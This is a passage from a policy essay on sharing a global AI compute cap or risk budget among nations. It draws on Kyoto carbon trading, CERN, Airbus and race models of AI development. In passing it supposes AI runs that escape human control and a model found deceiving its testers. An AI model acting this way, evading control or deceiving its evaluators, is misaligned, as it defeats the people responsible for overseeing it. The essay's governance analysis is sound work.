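All four countries could instead pool their 1,000 units in one project. This would be enough for three runs, and every member would have access to the results. Each country's influence would depend on how votes were allocated. If votes were proportional to units, C would have exactly half of them and could win a simple majority with any one partner. With the same votes but a two-thirds rule, A's vote would never change the result. One vote per country would give A a quarter of the votes. If votes were proportional to payments under the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator, A would have 65 percent and could decide every simple-majority vote alone.

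A would probably demand votes in proportion to money or hardware. It could also offer to host the project, but the others should be wary of accepting because a host government could seize the chips and the model in a dispute.

Abecassis and colleagues cite precedents including CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Members contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year in total, roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. A state that leaves loses its vote but can still read CERN's research, because CERN publishes it.

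Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German companies, and governments lent much of the money for its early aircraft. After British and Spanish companies joined, the French and German partners each held 37.9 percent, the British one 20 percent and the Spanish one 4.2 percent. The British partner sold its share in 2006 for €2.75 billion and did not keep the right to build the aircraft. An AI project would resemble Airbus more than CERN if its models were valuable and secret.

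Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to reach the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core research sites and could link members' data centres. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences either equally or in proportion to what they gave. Governments would supervise, but appointed managers would run the project, because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier collaborations. Their memo does not specify a voting rule or terms for leaving.

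Talent may be the proposal's best asset, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The proposal is weaker on hardware. It relies partly on five planned European sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, 500,000 of them would have less computing power than the Tennessee data centre has now. Most of the chips would also come from American companies, so the partnership would not be fully independent.

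Bridge powers are mostly rich or middle-income countries, and a country like D might join them only as a junior research partner, if at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of American allies led by the United States. Both arrangements would spread control beyond one country without giving people in D an equal say.

### Exempting one project from a global ceiling

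Some supporters of a per-run ceiling would exempt a single multinational project, sometimes called the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The consortium could study powerful models under strict security while everyone else stayed below the ceiling. Governments might accept the ceiling more readily if they could share in the consortium's results. Having only one project would also prevent a race between developers.

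Opponents reply that the ceiling exists because nobody, including an international staff, knows how to build such systems safely. They argue that the consortium shouldn't do runs above the ceiling if those runs are dangerous, and that countries will want to do their own if they are safe. They also think the public would accept a ban without exceptions more easily than a rule that lets a supposedly more responsible group go ahead.

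This argument is convincing against runs that could escape all human control, because no voting rule would make those safe. It is weaker for runs whose danger depends on how secure and careful the developers are, since one closely inspected project might be acceptable when twenty would not. An exemption would then need its own upper limit and outside inspectors with the power to stop a run.

An exemption for the consortium would widen the inequality between its members and other countries. Other countries could not exceed the ceiling even if they had enough chips, while members could train models that no outsider could match. An aggregate budget doesn't need such an exemption, since a joint project can use the units its members contribute.

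## Tradable allowances and unused surpluses

A country could sell its allowance if the allowance is too small for a frontier training run or if the country has no chips to use it on. The Kyoto Protocol let governments trade emission allowances, and some governments held far more than they needed.

### Cap and trade

In a cap-and-trade system, a regulator fixes total pollution, issues allowances that add up to that total and lets polluters buy and sell them. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for $10 and another only for $50. If the first cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare allowance to the second for $30, each is $20 better off and total emissions stay the same.

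Carbon dioxide suits such a market because cutting a tonne helps the climate equally wherever it happens, as Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013) explain in *Implementing Kyoto Through the Carbon Markets*. Wold and colleagues think the economic arguments for trading have, over time, won out over the objection that it lets polluters pay to avoid making cuts. They quote the economist Tom Tietenberg, who cites a finding that tradable catch quotas increased wealth in all 22 fisheries studied. The environmental benefits depended on other factors, including how strict the limit was and how well officials enforced it.

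When allowances can be traded, the parties that receive them need not be the ones that use them. The initial division determines who has to pay whom, and the market then determines who pollutes or, under a compute cap, who trains AI models.

### Kyoto's hot air

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country allowances for 2008–2012 based on its emissions in an earlier year, usually 1990. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, but by the time governments adopted the treaty in 1997, the collapse of the Soviet economy had pushed both countries' emissions far below that level. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculate that in 2008–2012 Russia emitted 36 percent less than in its base year and Ukraine 57 percent less. Both therefore owned allowances for emissions they were never going to produce. Critics called these allowances "hot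 air".

Negotiators knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it, but nobody could forecast its size. *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor) estimated that Russia's surplus would be between 9 million and 900 million tonnes of carbon, or at most 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, it turned out to be 5.8 billion, though this figure includes other greenhouse gases. Ukraine had 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion, and the total for all countries was over 13 billion.

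Governments and companies sold only about a tenth of this surplus. Eastern European countries exported a net 800 million allowances, mostly through companies' trades in the EU's carbon market. They also exported 630 million project credits, which countries could issue for projects that cut emissions. Morel and Shishlov put the revenue at a few billion euros. Estonia, for example, sold 72.6 million allowances for €388 million, a little over €5 each. Japan bought 226 million from various countries because its own allowances did not cover its emissions. Some sellers promised to spend the money on further emissions cuts, so that they were not just selling unused allowances.

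Demand for allowances and credits under the Kyoto Protocol was weak because the United States never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew. By 2014 a project credit cost about $0.10. At that price Canada could have covered its whole shortfall for $70–80 million, while its government had said that staying in would cost $14 billion. Canada's purchases would have raised the price, though probably not by much.

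Most of the surplus went unsold, so it did less direct damage than its size suggests. According to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), the participating countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, of which hot air accounts for 2.2 billion. They would therefore have met the target even without hot air. Morel and Shishlov estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part, the countries would have missed the target by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year without hot air, and governments would have had to make further cuts.

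The clearest harm came from the project credits. A country had to cancel one allowance for every credit it issued, so approving a worthless project meant making real cuts elsewhere if it had no allowances to spare, but lost it nothing if it had a large surplus. France, which had few spare allowances, judged projects at nitric acid plants by a much stricter baseline than Ukraine, which used the most lenient one possible.

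Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, find that about 95 percent of the 872 million Joint Implementation credits came from countries with a significant surplus of emission allowances. About three-quarters of all credits probably represented cuts that would have happened anyway. World emissions may have been 600 million tonnes higher than if the buyers had met their targets at home.

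When the Kyoto Protocol's first period ended in 2012, governments could carry up to 7 billion unused allowances into the second, which ran from 2013 to 2020. That figure excludes the allowances of Russia, which stayed out of the second period. At a conference in Doha, governments agreed that a country could use old allowances only to cover emissions above its new target. Under its pledged target, Ukraine could not have used any unless its emissions rose 79 percent above their 2008–2010 level.

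According to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*, the Doha rules also stopped countries from gaining a new surplus by choosing a weak target, despite strong objections from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But the rules did not settle what would happen after 2020. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) still counted 14.1 billion allowances from the first period and warned that several countries wanted to use them.

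### Surpluses under equal shares

Under equal per-capita shares of compute, C and D would also hold more allowances than they could use, but because they have not yet built an AI industry rather than because they have lost one. If current use is a fair measure of demand, C has 340 units to spare and D has 210. A wants 1,350 units more than its allowance and B wants 200 more, so they would buy the entire surplus.

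| Country | Allowance | Use without trade | Use if A buys the whole surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 500 | 160 | 160 |
| D | 250 | 40 | 40 |
| World | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

Trade more than doubles the world's training compute without anyone exceeding the cap. It also means A could make two frontier runs. Without trade there are none, because C, the only country with enough units for one, currently does too little training to use them.

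If governments chose 1,000 units because they considered that much training acceptable, they have no reason to complain when countries use all of it, though supporters of a strict cap may see this as a loophole. If governments think only 450 is acceptable, they should set the cap at 450 and allow trade. Relying on C and D to leave their units unused would work only until those countries built data centres.

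A different problem arises if the cap exceeds total demand. With a cap of 2,500 units, A would receive 125 and need another 1,275, but the other three countries would have 1,775 to spare. Because 500 units would go unsold, sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to zero. A would train as much as before, the world would use 2,000 units, as it does without a cap, and C and D would earn almost nothing.

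Unused surpluses became a problem under the Kyoto Protocol after the United States withdrew. *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* estimated that the remaining countries could meet their combined target anyway and the price of allowances would drop substantially.

### Two proposals for tradable AI permits

Two proposals from early 2026 apply cap and trade to AI. Both would issue permits to companies, and neither divides a budget among nations.

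Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count, using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade them. The number required would depend on an independent evaluation of the developer's safeguards and of how easily people could misuse the model:

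permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph suggests no values for the multiplier. If it were 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, a 300-unit run would require 240 permits for the first and 450 for the second. D could then make a frontier run with its own 250 permits if its developer was careful. But the cap would no longer fix total compute. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, 1,000 permits would cover 1,250 units of training. Allowing this extra compute is reasonable only if the multiplier measures danger well, which is difficult.

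Christoph would use random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. He acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into smaller runs to stay below the thresholds. He compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires more capital for riskier lending, and notes that banks also try to game the rules.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap on inference to save energy and help smaller companies. Companies would receive free allowances, which they could sell or save for later years. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances because OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, might then have to turn some away. They also reject auctions because companies might move to countries where they would not have to pay.

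| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|
| What the cap covers | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Power used for inference |
| How companies get permits | Auctions and trade | Free allocation and trade |
| What reduces a company's costs | Better safeguards | Fewer watts per operation |
| What poorer countries receive | Help with audits, evaluations and safety | Nothing directly |

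Bornstein and Bedi also model how a company would respond to trading. The company chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations improve its results, with the remaining error falling as 1/x^k, but each one costs an amount a. If the right to perform an operation trades at price b, the company does best with

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

With k and a both equal to 1, a price of 3 cuts the number of operations from 1 to 0.5. The company's allocation does not appear in the formula because, even if the company received its allowances free, it gives up b whenever it uses one instead of selling it. A larger allocation makes the company richer but does not change how much it computes. Similarly, A in the four-country example could end up with most of the compute after receiving only 5 percent of the allowances.

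The model assumes an allowance price above zero. If allowances were as plentiful as Kyoto's, companies would have almost no reason to compute less. Such a surplus could easily arise under Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme, because each company's allocation rises with the number of operations it performs. If every company doubled its operations, the total number of allowances would eventually double too, unless the regulator tightened the efficiency benchmark.

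### Arguments for and against selling units

The main argument for trade is that D's units are worth little to D unless it can sell them. If a unit sold for $10 million, D would earn $2.1 billion a year, or about $8 per person, and C would earn $3.4 billion. D could spend the money on the power stations and training it needs to use its own units later. Trade also moves compute to developers who can use it, although the buyers may simply be those with the most money.

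At this price A could buy the whole surplus for $5.5 billion, a little over half of what Epoch AI reports Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A would then do 60 percent of the world's training, down from 70 percent today. Trade would give C and D some income but leave control over AI almost as concentrated as before. That could be acceptable to people who support equal shares to spread the proceeds of AI, but not to those who want to share control.

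C and D might not get a good price, either. Once B has bought the 200 units it wants, A is the only buyer for the other 350, and it could make C and D compete on price. They would do better to sell together and hold units back until A paid more. *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* predicted that Russia and Ukraine could raise the price of permits in this way. *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* likewise pointed out that Kyoto units had value only to the extent that governments were willing to issue and trade them. But a cartel works only if every member holds back, and a poor government that needs money may sell early.

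A government might also sell rights that its citizens will need later. If D's training grew fivefold a year, as the largest runs have, D would need all 250 of its units in little more than a year. If its government had sold ten years of allowances in advance, later governments would have no right to train. Citizens might not receive the money from the sale, either. Darby reports in *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* that Kyoto's project credits enriched Russian and Ukrainian companies.

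The most serious objection is that units of compute, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, are not equally dangerous. When A buys 550 units that C and D would have left unused or used for many small models, it can put them into two frontier runs. Christoph's multiplier could make such runs more expensive, but an ordinary permit market would treat them like any other training.

### Limits, leases and auctions

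Restrictions on trade have very different effects depending on whether they apply to sellers or users:

| Rule | Units sold | World use | Most that A could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 450 | 50 |
| No country may sell more than a fifth of its allowance | 150 | 600 | 200 |
| No country may use more than 300 units | 350 | 800 | 300 |
| Free trade | 550 | 1,000 | 600 |

A limit on sales keeps units in countries that cannot use them, so it mostly acts as a hidden cut to the cap, and C and D lose income. A limit on use targets concentration more directly. If each country could use at most 300 units, A and B could make one frontier run each, and C and D could still sell 350 units. The treaty would have to count compute by developer as well as by location, or A's companies could avoid the limit by renting chips in C.

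Leasing would protect D's future governments, because D could transfer its units for one year or one run but could not sell its claim to later allowances. D might also ask for access to the resulting model as part of the lease. The transaction would still not be fully reversible, because A would keep the trained model after the units returned to D.

An auction could replace private deals between governments. If an international body sold all 1,000 units at $10 million each and divided the $10 billion by population, D would receive $2.5 billion and pay $0.4 billion for the 40 units it uses. It would keep $2.1 billion, the same amount it would earn by selling its surplus at that price. Unlike private deals, though, an auction would be public, a minimum price would limit A's power as the main buyer, and no government could quietly sell its allowances years ahead.

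Christoph would spend auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. This makes it harder for a government to waste the money, but the people of D might prefer to spend it on clinics. Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would move abroad, but this matters less under a treaty that covers every country with large data centres.

### Expiry and the European surplus

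The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, shows how long a surplus can last when allowances do not expire. Governments issued too many allowances at first, and the price crashed. The EU later created a reserve that withholds allowances from auctions when too many are in circulation. The reserve held more than 3 billion allowances at the end of 2022, and the EU cancelled 2.5 billion the next day, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026). It cancelled another 270 million in January 2026.

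Even after these cancellations, Sandbag (2026), a think tank, counted a surplus of 1.9 billion allowances, or 1.7 times the market's covered emissions in 2025. The official figure for 2025, 1.02 billion according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*, is lower because it excludes allowances held in reserves. Carbon Market Watch blames the surplus mainly on a cap that was too high from the start. It adds that the reserve can reduce future supply but cannot take back allowances companies already own.

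The market was still useful despite the surplus. Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, though other policies, such as support for wind and solar power, also contributed. Regulators could tighten the cap because the EU can legally bind its members.

A treaty organisation would find it harder than the EU to withdraw allowances. During the Copenhagen climate talks, PBL, a Dutch government research agency, concluded that cancelling Russia's surplus without its consent was viable but might drive Russia out of the treaty. The EU's rule for cancelling allowances is not secure either. In *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve*, Semenova mentions an amendment that would end the cancellations but had not yet taken effect.

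A compute treaty could avoid these disputes by stating from the start that every allowance expires at the end of its year, so that governments would never regard unused units as savings. C and D could still sell their surplus before the deadline, and an auction early in the year would stop A from waiting until C and D were desperate to sell. Expiry would keep a cap set too high in one year from weakening the next year's limit, though it would not correct a cap that exceeded demand every year. Without expiry, a surplus as large relative to a year's use as the one Sandbag counts in Europe would give the four countries 1,700 saved units, enough for five frontier runs on top of the annual cap.

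## Dividing a budget of risk

A compute cap treats all training alike, though some runs are far more dangerous than others. Christoph's risk multiplier would correct for this through the price of a permit. A risk budget would instead limit the total probability of catastrophe directly. The examples below use 1 percent a year as an illustration, not a recommendation.

Inspectors can count the compute a training run used, and that figure stays fixed, but the run's risk is an estimate that changes as people learn more. Experts might put the risk at 0.1 percent when the run begins and at 1 percent a year later, after finding that the model deceives its testers.

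### Risk limits for companies and systems

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of the numerical limits that regulators in older industries set on risk. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For rocket launches, the US aviation regulator used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a company could now offset more danger from debris with less from blast.

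Koessler and colleagues advised against relying on such limits alone for AI, because the estimates are too unreliable. They would use compute to pick out models that need scrutiny. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds would mainly help decide how much capability is too much. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), companies still work mostly with capability thresholds. Criteria for combining several risks into a total are often missing.

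*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes an explicit risk budget. Regulators would ideally set the total risk that society tolerates, and developers could take on risk up to that amount. A developer that wanted a better programming model might reserve more of its budget for the risk of cyberattacks. Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards determine the third. If the tolerance is fixed, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, and a developer that cannot provide them has to pause. Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

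Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a risk budget among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. If the hardware exceeds its share, unused budget for the data can keep the total within the limit, but Banerjee and Raju want each component to stay within its own share too. They treat the sum of the components' risks as an approximation because the components interact. Nobody can observe a component's risk directly, so they infer it from the system's behaviour.

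None of these schemes divides risk among nations, and some do not fix a world total at all. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring each developer to show that its risks are below set limits, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss of control. Like a per-run ceiling, a per-developer limit lets the total grow with the number of developers. If their risks were independent, 100 developers at this limit would together create about a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss of control.

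### Adding probabilities

Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 = 0.996 percent

This is almost the sum of the ten risks. But if all ten rely on the same safety method, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the total is only 0.1 percent.

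If ten developers' systems would all fail together, no natural measure shows how much of the risk budget each developer has used. Assigning each one the full 0.1 percent counts the same danger ten times. Assigning each the risk that would disappear if it stopped gives zero, because the other nine would still fail together. Negotiators could assign each developer a tenth of the total, but that would be a convention, not a measurement. Carbon budgets avoid this problem because one country's tonnes of carbon dioxide never overlap with another's.

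Large risks can't simply be added together, even when they are independent. If ten developers each pose an independent 10 percent risk, the total risk is about 65 percent, not 100. Converting each probability p into −ln(1 − p) solves this problem for independent risks, because the converted numbers add exactly, but it doesn't solve it for correlated ones.

Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which is easier to divide. If each of the ten developers has a 0.1 percent chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, and no two accidents would kill the same people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year whether or not the failures are correlated. Governments could divide a budget of expected deaths much as they would divide tonnes of emissions. The method fails for human extinction, because extinction can happen only once, even if several developers would each have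 caused it.

Risk also accumulates over time. A constant risk of 1 percent a year becomes 39.5 percent over 50 years. To keep the 50-year total at 1 percent, governments would have to limit the risk to about 0.02 percent a year. They might find that limit hard to keep, because a decade without a catastrophe leaves no visible sign that part of the budget has been used, whereas carbon dioxide from past emissions is still in the air. Each new government could conclude that the danger had passed and allow itself another 1 percent.

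### One percent among four countries

In the four-country example, suppose that all the danger comes from frontier runs and that each run carries a risk of 0.4 percent. A's four runs and B's one then create about 2 percent a year, and the countries agree to halve this. The climate schemes would divide the remaining 1 percent as follows, treating these small risks as if they added exactly:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
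|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current share of risk | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0 | 0 |
| Contraction and convergence, halfway | 0.43% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Equal per-capita shares | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | 0.95% | 0.15% | −0.09% | −0.01% |

C has ten times as many people as A, so equal per-capita shares would allow it to pose ten times as much risk to the world. As with training compute, a larger population does not mean C needs a larger allowance. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, C and D would have to reduce a risk they do not create, just as Italy would have to cut training it does not do.

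If all four countries use their whole allowances, their people face a total risk of about 1 percent under every rule. The choice of rule changes only how much of that risk each country may create.

*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* is a rare attempt to apply the climate schemes to AI risk. It is part of a website that Ozzie Gooen wrote in only a few days, mostly by himself but with substantial help from the AI model Claude. *About This Site* warns that some details may be invented, so the site is a source of ideas rather than evidence. It deals with "delegation risk", the risk of handing tasks over to AI systems, and adapts an equal share per person into an equal share per AI system. A company could double a system's allowance by splitting it into two systems. Another option, modeled on asking more of rich countries, gives smaller budgets to developers with advanced safety teams and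 larger ones to early-stage projects. But poor countries need energy, and a new project's need for flexibility is a much weaker reason to let it endanger other people.

### What equal exposure supports

A worldwide catastrophe would threaten everyone, including those licensed to add to the risk. This equal exposure supports, above all, a low total budget. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit an individual's risk of death from a hazardous activity to 1 in a million per year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a budget of 1 percent is 10,000 times that limit. Under a total of 1 in a million, A's equal per-capita share would be 1 in 20 million, and no frontier run in the example would come close to qualifying.

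Equal exposure is also a reason to give people an equal say in setting the total risk, as with a compute cap. Suppose people in A would accept a risk of 2 percent a year, people in B 1 percent, people in C 0.5 percent and people in D 0.1 percent. If each person has one vote, the majority settles on C's figure. A populous country again has the most influence, but the limit it helps choose also binds its own developers.

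A majority can still impose a danger on people who reject it, and many people object to this. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gamblers normally stake what is theirs, but on his account the companies are also risking other people's lives. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the grounds on which a risk can be acceptable. If consent were strictly required, anyone could veto the risk.

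If each of billions of people had a veto, somebody would always refuse, and the budget would be zero. That may be the right answer for extinction, but a veto also harms people without their consent, such as a patient who dies waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped discover. A veto for each country would be more workable. In the example, it would set the total at D's 0.1 percent, unless A persuaded D to accept more.

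A might do that by paying. Compensation for extinction has to be paid in advance, since nobody would be alive to receive it afterwards. If a treaty valued each life at $1 million, a 0.05 percent yearly chance of killing everyone would cost $500 per person, and A would owe $475 billion a year to the 950 million people outside its borders. Few AI industries could afford that, which suggests that, if the risk is anywhere near that high, developers now impose a large cost on others without compensating them. A market price would be much lower because poor people would accept less money for the same risk, so the treaty would need to value every life equally. Even then, payment would not satisfy someone who wouldn't take the risk at any price.

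Compensation could therefore supplement an equal say over a low total risk, but a rich country should not be able to pay to raise the limit for people who still object.

### The duty to reduce risk

Responsibility and capacity make more sense as grounds for reducing risk than for permitting it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 who was most vulnerable to AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The groups best placed to act therefore have less to lose than users and the public, which weakens their incentive to act.

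Saeri and colleagues distinguish three aspects of responsibility: who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator covers these only in part, because a rich country without AI developers can pay a great deal and have no control over whether a training run in another country is safe.

The indicator would also spread one developer's costs across other countries. Suppose better security for A's runs costs $1 billion a year. At the indicator values used earlier, C would pay $90 million and D $13 million to make A's products safer. It seems fairer for A's developers to pay for their own safeguards and for all countries to share the cost of common defences, such as watching for new pathogens. Payments to the common fund should not excuse a developer from meeting its own limit.

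### Estimates and the people who make them

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures including 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers "a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers a catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

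Definitions matter just as much in careful surveys. For Saeri and colleagues, either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. Their experts put the chance of one from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent over five years if nobody adds further safeguards, or about 4.7 percent a year. They also cite a forecasting tournament that estimated a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century, or roughly 0.04 percent a year if spread evenly. The first risk is almost five times a budget of 1 percent a year, while the second would use about one twenty-fifth of it.

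The survey's results also can't be added up to give a total risk. The experts gave each of 24 risks a chance of more than 5 percent even with practical safeguards, so the sum would exceed 120 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be at least 71 percent, but they overlap. For example, an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under two headings. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

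For a treaty, uncertainty about the risk of each run would matter more than the choice of allocation rule. With an allowance of 0.5 percent, C could make ten frontier runs a year if assessors put the risk of each at 0.05 percent, one if they put it at 0.5 percent, and none if they put it at 5 percent. A tenfold disagreement about risk changes the number of runs a country can make as much as the tenfold difference in population between A and C does.

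Experience would correct the risk estimates only slowly. Airlines fly so much that their accident records show a lot about their safety, but ten years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish a developer with a true risk of 1 percent a year from one with a risk of 0.1 percent. The first has a 90 percent chance of such a record, and the second has a 99 percent chance.

Estimators also have an interest in the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds reward low estimates, and companies now largely assess themselves. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and relied partly on later tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned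 AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Verbal ratings like these can't be subtracted from a numerical budget. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. Governments would have the same motive to understate the danger from their own developers, and they would also have a motive to exaggerate the danger from their rivals' developers.

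Developers can also understate risk through their choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers assess only the risk a model adds to what already exists, which sometimes includes competitors' models. If ten models in turn each add 0.1 percentage points, every developer can report a small increase while the total rises by one percentage point. A budget would need a fixed baseline for all countries.

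Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step towards a harm, so that no one can easily steer the result. For a biological attack, the steps run from the idea to the release. These measures make the estimate harder to manipulate, but they don't make it precise, because errors in the steps multiply. If each of five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If each has a 30 percent chance, it succeeds about 0.24 percent of the time, roughly a thirteenth as often.

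An international body that assessed every developer by the same method could at least treat countries alike. If it underestimated all risks tenfold, each country would still receive its agreed share of the budget, but the total risk would be nearly 10 percent a year instead of the estimated 1 percent.

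## Whether spreading frontier compute raises the risk of catastrophe

Moving compute between countries may change the risk of catastrophe, whereas moving emission allowances doesn't change the climate damage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world equally whoever emits it. If a frontier training run moves from one country to another, the risk could rise or fall depending on how careful the new developers are, whom they are racing and who can steal the finished model.

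People who want to limit frontier compute to a few developers argue that each additional developer could cause an accident or have a model stolen. They also expect developers who fear losing to a rival to shorten safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others have not. Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that a monopoly by a responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition because society would have more time to regulate.

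Under a fixed cap, however, more developers does not necessarily mean more runs. If A makes two frontier runs with a risk of 0.4 percent each, and a new treaty gives one of those runs to C, the total risk stays the same as long as C is as careful as A and guards its model equally well. The total risk rises if competition makes both A and C less careful. Economists and philosophers have built several models of that effect.

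### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

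Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The price is a greater chance of disaster, but the team pays it only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

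s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams increases the danger because each team wins less often and so bears less of the cost of its own recklessness. With μ = 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, so a treaty that doubled the number of frontier developers would leave this risk unchanged if it also halved the hostility between them. Nobody knows whether a fairer division of compute would reduce hostility that much, but Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

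Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. With μ = 1, when cutting corners helps more, it rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

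If every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched enemies would take no precautions. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous in a later model by Stafford and colleagues. That counts against giving several rivals equal amounts of frontier compute, but a large gap may cause trouble too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a behavioural experiment in which people in a two-player AI race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led players to choose unsafe development.

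### Later models

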